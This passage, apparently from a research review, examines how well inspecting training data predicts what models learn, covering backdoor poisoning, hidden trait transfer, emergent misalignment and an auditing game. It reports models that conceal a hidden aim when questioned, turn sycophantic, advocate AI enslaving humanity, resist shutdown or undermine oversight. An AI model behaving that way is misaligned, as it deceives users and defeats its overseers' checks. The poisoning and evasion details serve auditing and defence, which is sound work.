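| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

The labels shifted students' preferences for cats and lions in the expected directions, but the original labels hardly changed their preference for pandas. The method also needs access to the judge's internal probabilities, whereas most LLM judges only write down which answer they prefer. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge do this, the results were weaker and inconsistent. If the trait was only in the judge's prompt, students trained on the original labels usually favoured the target animal less than students trained on the reversed labels. A judge fine-tuned to have the trait gave better results for lions and pandas but not for cats. The experiment is therefore good evidence that labels can transmit a trait, but it gives little reason to think an ordinary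 LLM judge would transmit one by accident.

Hu and colleagues tested a related method from Aden-Ali and colleagues on existing preference data. They started with 740,000 pairs of answers from a public collection and used a small language model to select 25,000 whose labels best agreed with a chosen trait. They made one selection for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and another for harmful behaviour. They cut each answer to its first 20 tokens but wrote no new answers and changed no labels.

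They then trained five models on each selection: the small model that made it and four others they describe as unrelated. All five showed more of the intended trait than the same models trained on a random selection from the collection. The researchers measured sycophancy, for example, by how much a model's answers to factual questions changed when the user stated a belief.

In the number-sequence experiments, a trait usually does not transfer when the student comes from a different model family. With selected preference data it did transfer, so an auditor cannot rule out a hidden trait just because the developer's model is unrelated to the one that selected the data. Aden-Ali and colleagues report that the selected pairs look unrelated to the trait. An auditor who checked them one at a time would be reading genuine examples from the original collection, and the dataset's effect comes from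 the selection rather than from any single pair. Comparing the selected pairs with those left out might reveal more, but an auditor can do that only if the developer supplies both.

Hu and colleagues built all their datasets to have such effects, and they note that other researchers have begun to find evidence of similar effects in ordinary use. It remains unclear how often these effects occur by accident.

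Traits can also survive in instruction data, which consists of ordinary requests and answers. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that detectors told what to look for flagged under 6% of the samples in trait-carrying datasets, and that the trait survived filtering. They did not formally test human reviewers.

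## Readable data with unexpected effects

A person reading the number-sequence files could not tell harmful data from harmless data. Even when everything relevant is visible, inspectors may describe a dataset accurately and still mispredict what a model will learn from it.

An inspector can see what the data contains and still draw the wrong conclusion about its effect. This problem needs a different remedy from a missed hidden signal, which closer examination may turn up. Rereading faulty computer code will not reveal that training on it can make a model hostile in conversation. To foresee that, an inspector has to know how models generalise from their training. Forecasting can improve with experience, so defenders of inspection have a better answer here than they had for the number sequences.

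### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues found the best-known case in 2025. Li, Dai and colleagues say in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the discovery was accidental. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security vulnerabilities, then asked the models questions unrelated to programming.

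*Nature* published the study in January 2026. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical reflections, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

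One control group of models trained on secure code, and another on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither dataset produced the effect, although *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the misalignment in the teaching version as "largely" gone. The code was nearly the same with and without the teaching purpose, so the vulnerabilities alone cannot explain the result. The assistant's apparent intention differed, because in one dataset it helps a teacher and in the other it gives faulty code to someone who did not ask for it.

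The teaching control shows that the effect depended on a difference between the datasets that a reader can understand. An inspector could tell the two datasets apart in a minute, but it would have been hard to predict that this difference would decide whether the model became hostile. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a popular account of later research, mentions a pre-registered survey in which AI safety experts failed to predict the spread of misalignment. This second-hand report is only weak evidence about what experts expected.

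The result also depends on the model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on the same insecure code from different points in its pretraining. Some versions became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining went on. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in models with more than 200 billion parameters but not in those with fewer than 70 billion. Li and colleagues, however, produced the effect in models with 14 to 32 billion. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is also sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A difference in the length of the answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

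### Harmless facts and neutral answers

A reviewer can at least see the fault in insecure code, but in "weird generalization", which Betley and colleagues described in December 2025, the training data can consist of harmless facts. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that the team fine-tuned a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to behave in general as if it were living in that century. The team's other datasets used material such as city names, and the effects included a pro-Israel slant.

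An inspector would have no reason to reject any single bird name. After reading the whole list, they would probably notice that every name was old, but they might expect the model to learn only outdated facts about birds. The effect does not seem specific to one model. Ye and colleagues later found many other datasets that produce a 19th-century persona in a small model, and 85% of those datasets did the same in all five of the other models they tried.

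Training a model on odd tastes can have a similar effect. In one dataset that Li and colleagues used, the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.88% of a model's coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. Another group had earlier found 4.01% after training on insecure code. These rates are low and come from only eight questions, but they suggest that training data can cause misalignment without containing anything malicious.

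Ordinary preference data can make a model more sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied the public training data for OLMo 3, an open language model, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had a user insist that it was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

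Only 4% of the preference data was multi-turn conversations. A search found 11 examples in which the user made a factual correction, and the assistant did not abandon a correct answer to please the user in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference.

The sycophancy seems to come from which models wrote the answers. In about half the data, a large model had written every preferred answer and a much smaller one every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to the user. Training on that half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of writer models, the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the rates of the models trained on their answers (R² = 0.76).

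This case combines both failures. A reader could not have seen sycophancy in the text, because each example looked neutral. But an auditor who knew which models had written the answers, and had tested those models, could have predicted the effect well.

Training has also had unexpected effects on commercial models, as business-skills training did on Claude Opus 4.7. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that several released models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, systematically use trained behaviours in the wrong context, and attributes this to data from the later stages of training.

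### Why narrow training spreads

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment through personas. In this account, a model learns during pretraining to write in the voice of many kinds of characters, and fine-tuning makes some of them more prominent. As *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it, insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model towards such characters, including their other habits. Some researchers represent these characters as persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations.

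Experiments support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful data. Removing them from the activations during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%.

If the persona account is right, an inspector should ask what sort of person would have written the answers. That question separates insecure code from the teaching version and gives a reasonable forecast for the bird names, but an inspector would also have to consider the format of the data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning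 on synthetic instructions and responses based on the same content did. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct, in which case there may be no particular character to look for.

A different explanation is that broad misbehaviour is easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research in which the general solution was more stable and had a lower loss than one confined to the task. On this view, inspectors should expect bad behaviour to spread unless something in the data trains the model to limit it. The summary also mentions a geometric account based on superposition, the overlap between features that a model stores in the same internal values. Training that strengthens one feature may then strengthen another merely because the two overlap, and someone inspecting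 the data would be unlikely to guess which.

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on questions that resemble the training data, rather than a switch to an evil persona. They measured how far each test question was from the training data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Closer questions drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Prompting a model to act evil did not produce this pattern.

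They also rewrote datasets in a different format but kept the content. For example, bad medical advice became a computer function that returned the same advice, and insecure code became a reply to someone asking for help. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. An inspector who judged only the content would have predicted the same effect from both versions. The finding counts against a complete switch of persona, but it does not rule out personas altogether, since a change of format could also change which character the text suggests.

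How far a behaviour spreads also depends on earlier training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers first trained models to continue ordinary web text under a special prompt as they would have without the prompt. They then trained an unwanted behaviour under the same prompt. The first stage looked harmless, but it made the unwanted behaviour spread more widely in all nine conditions. In one condition, a measure of how confined the behaviour was to the special prompt fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

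Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern in the spread. Let p_in be the rate of bad behaviour on the training topic and p_out the rate on some other topic. Then, approximately,

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal (bell) curve. The slope β says how strongly behaviour on the other topic follows behaviour on the training topic. For a given pair of topics, five models of different designs fell on roughly the same line when the researchers trained all their layers. After training on bad medical advice, for instance, the line fitted the rate of unsafe do-it-yourself advice very closely (R² = 0.97).

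Someone who knows the line can estimate p_out from p_in, but p_in has to be measured on the trained model, so an inspector cannot get it by reading the data. The slope also depends on the developer's choices. In the same medical example, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trainable and 0.37 when only the last three were.

### Can inspectors learn from past cases?

Now that researchers know about insecure code and old bird names, inspectors can add them to a checklist and could recognise other datasets of the same kind. This partly supports the argument, in defence of inspection, that such surprises happen only once.

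Knowing about past cases does not guarantee good forecasts. Chen and colleagues asked 17 leading language models to predict whether particular datasets would cause particular failures. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random case of failure as riskier than a random case without one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, although general information about emergent misalignment was widely available by then.

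Chen and colleagues' own structured procedure scored 0.80. Its most important input, a rating of how strongly the data pushed a model towards misbehaviour of any kind, correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures. A checklist may therefore work better with general questions about the data than with a list of forbidden topics. However, most of the harmful datasets in this test contained examples of the misbehaviour, so the score is little evidence of how well the procedure would work on data that looks as harmless as bird names.

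Ye and colleagues tested more innocent-looking data. In 86% of trials, the best language model named a behaviour that the dataset caused, but it named the intended behaviour in only 57%. Its other answers were usually that a model trained on the data would resist being shut down, and 67% of the datasets did cause this. An inspector can therefore be right fairly often by knowing what commonly goes wrong, without understanding the particular dataset.

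The table gives a rough judgement of what a checklist based on the published cases would catch.

| Training data | Unexpected effect | Would the checklist catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, bad medical advice | Harmful answers on other topics | Yes |
| Outdated bird names | 19th-century persona | Yes, if the inspector looks for patterns across the whole dataset |
| Unusual aesthetic tastes | Some misaligned answers | Yes for close copies, but the general rule is unclear |
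| Neutral answers from a sycophantic model | Sycophancy | Not from the text alone |
| Business-skills training | Dishonesty | Only with a rule so broad that it would also flag much useful training |
| Ordinary-looking data chosen by a search program | Various | Often not |
| Number sequences from a model with a hidden trait | The same trait | No |

An inspector who finds harmful training data may also choose a test that misses its effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training a model on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. An inspector who read enough of the recipes would find the poison. But when 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model seemed aligned on standard questions and misbehaved when the conversation involved fish or the sea. To test for the problem, the inspector would have to predict where it would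 appear.

Checklists can also miss differences in harm within a category. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports on two subsets selected using influence scores, each containing 5% of a bad-advice dataset. One caused up to 60% misalignment, while the other caused only 20%. A topic-based rule would treat both subsets the same way, and it might also reject the harmless teaching version of the insecure code.

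Rejecting too much training data can leave a model without useful skills. After Anthropic removed the business-skills training, Claude Opus 4.8 no longer showed the same dishonesty in a simulated vending-machine business, but it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. At the highest effort setting, it finished with about $3,000, compared with nearly $11,000 for Opus 4.7.

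## How well inspectors detect harmful training data

Researchers have run only a few experiments to measure how often inspectors are wrong. An inspector's false negative rate is the share of harmful examples they pass as clean, and their false positive rate is the share of clean examples they flag as harmful. Most of the measurements are for planted poisons, because the experimenter knows exactly which examples are harmful.

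### An experiment with professional annotators

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies on 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Each dataset had 100 poisoned pictures and used a different attack. A separate group of three annotators inspected each dataset. They viewed every picture with its label on a web page and had to decide whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

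| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned pictures that annotators missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.33% |
| Label and picture | 10 | 10.8% |
| Picture only | 5 | Over 86% |

The annotators also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. Someone who flagged a tenth of the pictures at random would miss about 90% of the poisons, so the annotators did little better than guessing against the attacks in the bottom row, which include clean-label poisoning.

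In a dataset where the attacker had altered only the pictures, not the labels, annotators would flag about 82 of the 900 clean pictures and 14 of the 100 poisoned ones. This assumes they wrongly flag clean pictures at the same rate in every dataset. Discarding every flagged picture would lower the poisoned share only from 10% to about 9.5%, because annotators would pass poisoned and clean pictures at similar rates, roughly 86% and 91%. If the attacker had flipped labels instead, the same procedure would lower the poisoned share to about 1%.

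Many automated defences need a small set of pictures known to be clean, and they may fail if even 1% of that set is poisoned. When Zeng and colleagues tested this, a single poisoned picture among 100 cut the share of poisons that one detector caught from 99.95% to 3.11%. For a program that removes backdoors, 8 poisoned pictures among 1,000 raised the attack's success rate from 12.58% to 81.82%.

People were much better than existing automated methods at detecting attacks that changed labels, but worse than most of them at detecting attacks that changed only the picture. A developer worried about both kinds of attack therefore has reason to use people and software together.

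The experiment used only one dataset, with pictures 32 pixels square, and Zeng and colleagues say resolution and subject matter might affect how well people do. The annotators also apparently had no training in what to look for, so a specialist who had studied examples of each attack might catch more. But detection could be harder in practice, because real attackers often need to poison far less than 10% of the data. Zeng and colleagues cite a clean-label backdoor that works with 0.05%, and an inspector who sees one poisoned picture in 2,000 is probably less alert than one who sees one in ten.

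### Readers who knew what to look for

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), a study of backdoors in programs that classify text, tested how well people could spot poisoned film reviews after some preparation. Seven students, all native English speakers, first labelled and rated reviews, many of them poisoned, to learn what the poisons were like. After a practice round with explanations, they looked for the poisoned reviews on pages that each mixed ten clean reviews with ten poisoned ones, each made by a different attack.

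Nine of the attacks usually fooled the classifier, and the students missed between 22% and 76% of the poisons from these. They missed 94% of the poisons from the tenth attack, but it fooled the classifier only 11% of the time. This suggests that an attack that leaves no visible trace may also have little effect, which would help inspectors. However, one of the newer attacks succeeded almost every time even though the students missed 64% of its poisons. The students also knew that each page contained many poisons, which an auditor of a real corpus would not know.

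Inspectors can also practise on poison that people have already put online. Poison Fountain is a service that feeds plausible but faulty text and code to the programs that collect AI training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 322 of its documents for false facts, broken logic, and nonexistent or misused programming functions. Three researchers read every document and found at least one defect in 219 (68%). Their agreement with each other scored 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

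Software did much worse on the same material. Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the human verdicts at only 0.16 to 0.57 on that scale. A standard filtering procedure for code passed 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such filters check a document's format but not whether its content is correct.

Careful human reading has value here, but the researchers knew where the documents came from and did not mix in ordinary ones, so the study gives no false positive rate. The readers agreed closely, which shows they were consistent, but they could still have been wrong. They found nothing wrong with about a third of the documents, and an inspector using the same criteria would have passed those.

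### The auditing game

The best result for reading training data comes from a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden aim, then asked four teams that knew nothing about the aim to find out what was wrong with the model.

The aim concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on machine-written articles, memos and abstracts about these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general habit of doing whatever reward models supposedly favour. The researchers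 then trained it to conceal this when questioned.

Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, including 4.5 million text sequences from pretraining. About one in 10,000 of these sequences discussed the invented errors. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send the model messages and read its replies.

| Team | What it used | Found the hidden aim? | Working hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
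|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internal features, training data | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Internal features, messages, training data | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Messages, training data | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | No | Over 14 | Over 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features and let researchers look up the training passages that activate each one most. The researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviours, checked which features became active, and found the articles about reward models through one of them.

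Team 3 had agreed not to use this tool. Instead, the team wrote the opening of a secret note in the model's voice and let the model continue it. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which were good terms to search for in the data. Before searching for them, the team found one of the articles by searching for two fictional people named in a training example.

The teams mostly got their leads from the model and then used the data to explain them. None found the articles by reading at random, and reading 1,000 random sequences would have given only about a 10% chance of coming across one. Marks and colleagues later tested whether searching the data alone could have been enough. In a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, Team 1's sentence brought up one of the articles in 20th place. Keyword searches for the model's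 odd behaviours usually failed. An auditor might therefore succeed with the data alone, but would need a good query.

The comparison between Teams 3 and 4 is the most informative about the value of training data. Team 3 had the model's weights but in practice only exchanged messages with it, so the main difference in what the two teams used was the training data. The teams also had different members, though, and comparing only two teams can't separate the effect of the members from the effect of the data.

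Marks and colleagues warn that the game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with access to the data. The articles openly described the errors that the model had learned to exploit, whereas in a real case an unwanted aim might come from many scattered influences, none of which mentions it. The articles also appeared next to each other in the files, so finding one revealed several more, and the model that wrote them kept reusing the same fictional names. The result is good evidence that auditors can trace a hidden aim to documents that describe it, but gives much less reason to expect success with something like the owl-loving teacher's number sequences, which contain no description to search for.

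*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) describes a similar model, built from Llama 3.3 70B and released with its training data. The new model's aim is harder to expose. Marks and colleagues had found two unusual prompting methods that exposed the original model's aim in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but both almost always failed on the new model. Automated questioning also failed, even when the questioner could write the beginning of the model's replies, as Team 3 had done. An auditor of this model would probably have to rely more on its training data or its internal features.

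The main contribution of Sheshadri and colleagues is to let anyone outside Anthropic repeat the game, perhaps with more teams and harder data. They did not run another game themselves, so their work does not retest whether auditors can find the articles. They also used the original study's articles, which describe the behaviour openly.

### Harm that is in the contents

Inspectors are good at using evidence like the documents in the game, because the meaning of those documents matched what the model learned from them. The same is true of the web corpora with no usable text and the documents about biological threats that *Deep Ignorance* filtered out.

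Inspectors can also recognize illegal images and private information without knowing how models are trained. A developer has a reason to remove a photograph that is illegal to possess, or a page that gives someone's home address and medical history, whatever a model would learn from it. These cases are difficult because the collection is too large for anyone to look at every picture or page.

### How much an inspector would have to read

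An inspector has to come across a poisoned document before they can recognise it, and an attacker may need very few such documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training data that contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but the attack failed with 100.

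The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues planted a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect might need more documents or better timing.

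An inspector who opened one of the gibberish documents would probably see at once that something was wrong. The problem is the chance of opening one. If k of the N documents in a corpus are poisoned and an inspector reads n at random, the chance of seeing at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

Suppose that 250 documents in a corpus of 10 million are poisoned and an inspector reads 10,000 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned document is 1 − (1 − 0.000025)^10,000, or about 22%. An honest and perfectly accurate inspector would therefore find nothing in almost four out of five such audits.

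Less obvious poisons would make this worse. As a rough illustration, the last two columns of the table use the error rates from the experiment with altered pictures, in which annotators missed 86% of poisons and flagged 9.13% of clean examples. The rates for text could be quite different.

| Documents read | Chance of seeing a poison | Chance of recognising one | Clean documents wrongly flagged |
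|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 22% | 3% | 910 |
| 50,000 | 71% | 16% | 4,600 |
| 120,000 | 95% | 34% | 11,000 |

Reading 120,000 documents at a minute each would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. False alarms would also be a serious problem. Someone would have to investigate 11,000 clean documents for a one-in-three chance that the flagged documents also included a poisoned one.

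Random reading becomes less effective as corpora grow, if the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays about the same. If 100 million documents include 250 poisoned ones, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has a 2.5% chance of seeing one. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing what to read. An attacker's documents may come from a few websites or share an unusual phrase, so an auditor could group the corpus by source and read some of each group. The successful teams in the auditing game also narrowed their search before they read much, but they had a model to query and knew something was wrong with it.

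For some attacks, even a small sample is likely to include poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of the hidden preferences in their instruction data depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. Someone who opened ten random examples from either dataset would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, but might not recognise it.

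### The missing experiment on hidden traits

One of Draganov's datasets makes models express fondness for the United Kingdom. A typical example pairs a question about what an API is with the answer "A software intermediary", which contains no hint of the trait. Other answers might give an attentive reader a clue, such as one that lists "bin liners", a British term, among the things people forget to buy for a party. An LLM judge that had been told about the attack removed that answer, but models trained on data filtered this way still acquired the trait.

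No controlled study appears to have measured how well people detect text that carries a hidden trait. The students who read film reviews were looking for backdoor triggers, and the machine-learning researchers in the study by Ye and colleagues read datasets that a search program had chosen. Neither experiment compared text from a model with a trait to text from the same model without it.

Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could have one model answer the same requests with and without a trait, give readers the results unlabeled, and count how often they miss the trait or report one that isn't there. Some readers could see both versions and others only one, to measure how much it helps to have a clean version for comparison. People would probably do no better than chance on number sequences, but results for ordinary prose are harder to predict, because a reader might notice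 a turn of phrase that a filter passes. At present, an auditor who finds no hidden trait in a dataset has no measured false negative rate to report with that finding.

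## Testing what the data does by training on it

An auditor who cannot rely on reading a dataset can train a model on it and measure the result. A training-effect test does this with two copies of the same model:

1. Fine-tune one copy on the data under audit.
2. Fine-tune the other copy, with the same settings, on a control dataset that is as similar as possible but lacks the suspected property.
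3. Ask both copies the same questions.
4. Compare how often each gives an answer that would indicate a problem.

The test works the same way for number sequences, altered photographs and old bird names, because the auditor measures what training did to the model and doesn't need to explain why. The result applies only to the model, training recipe and behaviour the auditor chose.

### Choosing the control

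The easiest comparison is with the original model, but fine-tuning on harmless data also changes a model's behaviour, so a difference may have nothing to do with the suspect content. Chen and colleagues allowed for this when they measured the outcomes their forecasts had to predict, using harmless questions and answers about subjects such as astronomy and music theory as controls. They counted a dataset as causing a failure only if the failure rate rose significantly above the original model's, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would typically shift that model. About 22% of the combinations in their test set met both conditions.

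A better control differs from the suspect dataset in only one respect. Draganov and colleagues made one by using the same teacher model and the same instruction to be brief, but leaving out the system prompt that gave the teacher its preference. Models trained on the control almost never named the teacher's favourite, so neither short answers nor the teacher's ordinary style could explain the preference in models trained on the suspect dataset.

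Outside auditors can rarely do this, because they don't know what to leave out. They could instead create the control data by having a trusted model answer the same requests, which would keep the topics and format similar. But the control data would also reflect the trusted model's habits. If that model were as sycophantic as the one that wrote the suspect data, both copies would become equally sycophantic and the test would show no difference. Comparing both copies with the original model would reveal the sycophancy they had in common.

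### How many answers and how many training runs

Suppose that a trait appears in 5% of the control model's answers and 12% of the other model's. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this rise (80% power), with only a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two rates are really the same. The number of answers needed from each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

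where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. This gives 7.85 × 0.1531 / 0.0049, or about 250 answers per model.

The formula assumes the answers are independent. Chen and colleagues asked 200 questions 20 times each, and those 4,000 answers carry less information than answers to 4,000 different questions would. They also looked for 16 kinds of failure, and 16 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 56% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by 16 would fix this but raise the requirement to about 450 answers per model.

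Variation between training runs is a more serious problem. Two runs on the same data produce different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed sets things like the order of the examples. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, student models trained in the same way ended with accuracies from 26% to 76%.

Suppose the trait's average rate is 5% for both datasets but varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An auditor who trained one model on each dataset and collected 250 answers from each model would find a statistically significant difference about 27% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 4,000 answers from each, this would happen about 74% of the time. Collecting more answers makes this error more likely because it measures the chance difference between the two models more precisely.

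The remedy is to train several models on each dataset. With k runs per dataset and N answers per dataset in total, the variance of the measured difference is approximately

2σ²/k + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/N

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The table shows what detecting the rise from 5% to 12% would then require if σ is 2 percentage points.

| Training runs per dataset | Answers needed per dataset |
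|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 680 |
| 3 | 430 |
| 5 | 330 |
| 10 | 280 |

These figures assume the auditor already knows σ. Two or three runs give only a rough estimate of it, so five would be safer. There is little published evidence on how large σ usually is. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) retrained models with the training data in three different orders and found that most of them showed the trait about equally often. They did this for only one trait, a set of false beliefs about baking cakes. But Ye and colleagues found that some datasets failed to reproduce their effect in a second run on the same model.

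### Cheaper versions of the test

Most developers can afford ten fine-tuning runs on a thousand examples, but nobody can pretrain a leading model ten times to test a corpus. An auditor of pretraining data therefore has to use a smaller model, part of the data or a shorter run.

Some evidence suggests that a smaller model can be informative. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset influenced the outcome more than the choice of model or the type of failure did. But they also gave a language model the results of weaker models trained on the same data and had it forecast the results for stronger models. Its forecasts were less accurate than those from their own procedure, which does not train on the data.

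Draganov and colleagues' results show how misleading a single stand-in model could be. They trained three models on data from the same teacher, once with a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan and once with a hidden preference for Catholicism. The table shows how often each model then named the target, or something closely related, as its favourite. The rate was 0% for every model trained on control data.

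| Model trained on the data | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

An auditor who used only the Gemma model might have missed the preference for Reagan, and one who used only the Qwen model would have underestimated the preference for Catholicism. Testing several unrelated models reduces this risk. Tests on small models may also underestimate the danger, because the hidden preferences transferred more strongly to larger models in the Gemma 3 family.

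Training on a random sample of the data can reveal problems that depend on the proportion of harmful examples, but it can miss problems that depend on their number. The strength of the hidden preferences Draganov studied depended on the proportion, which is about the same in a random tenth of a dataset as in the whole. Souly and colleagues' backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents, and 100 were too few. A random tenth of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents would include only about 25, so training on it would probably not reveal the backdoor.

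### Asking the trained model

The simplest measurement is to ask the trained model direct questions. Draganov and colleagues used 50 versions of "name your favourite", and also asked for the model's least favourite to check that it was not just mentioning the target more often. Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. Answers to such questions are easy to score, but the results may not carry over to conversation. After Chen and colleagues removed suspect examples from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, models trained on the remaining data usually chose the misaligned options less often, but an audit based on conversations showed little improvement.

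A test can only detect behaviour that the auditor thinks to ask about, and the auditor can get ideas for what to ask from the training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had a language model audit eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, 20 times each. Every individual example in the harmful datasets would have passed a content filter. The auditor gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers varied what it could use.

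| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs detected at a 1% false positive rate | Chance that a harmful job scored above a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 56% |
| A standard set of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% | 76% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 85% |
| Data, questions, and harmful requests adapted to fit the data | 47.7% | 87% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 81% |

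Questioning the models without seeing the data was little better than guessing. Reading the data was the most useful single source of evidence, and combining it with tests more than doubled the detection rate. The auditor often needed the data to work out how to prompt the model to show what it had learned. The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern, because each set-up included only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false positive rate means one audit wrongly flagged. One combination of tools detected 4.2% of harmful jobs at that rate but 59.5% at a rate of 5%.

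*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game that resembles a training-effect test. One team trained two similar models, one on harmless data and one on data with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team tried to identify the harmful model. For image classifiers, the second team identified it every time using adversarial attacks and hints. For language models, it needed hints about the kind of input that triggered the behaviour.

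Draganov and colleagues report that audits after training sometimes caught their hidden preferences, but did worse when the preference appeared only under a particular condition. Testing a model by querying it also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if secure digital signatures exist, someone who controls the training process can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of this kind can find.

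### Automated conversations

Some behaviour appears only over a longer exchange. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a language model acts as an auditor. It plays the user and simulates the tested model's environment, including the results of its actions. Another model then judges the transcript. The auditor starts from a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation to create. Anthropic first tried 111 seed instructions on 14 models and observed behaviour such as deception and attempts to undermine oversight.

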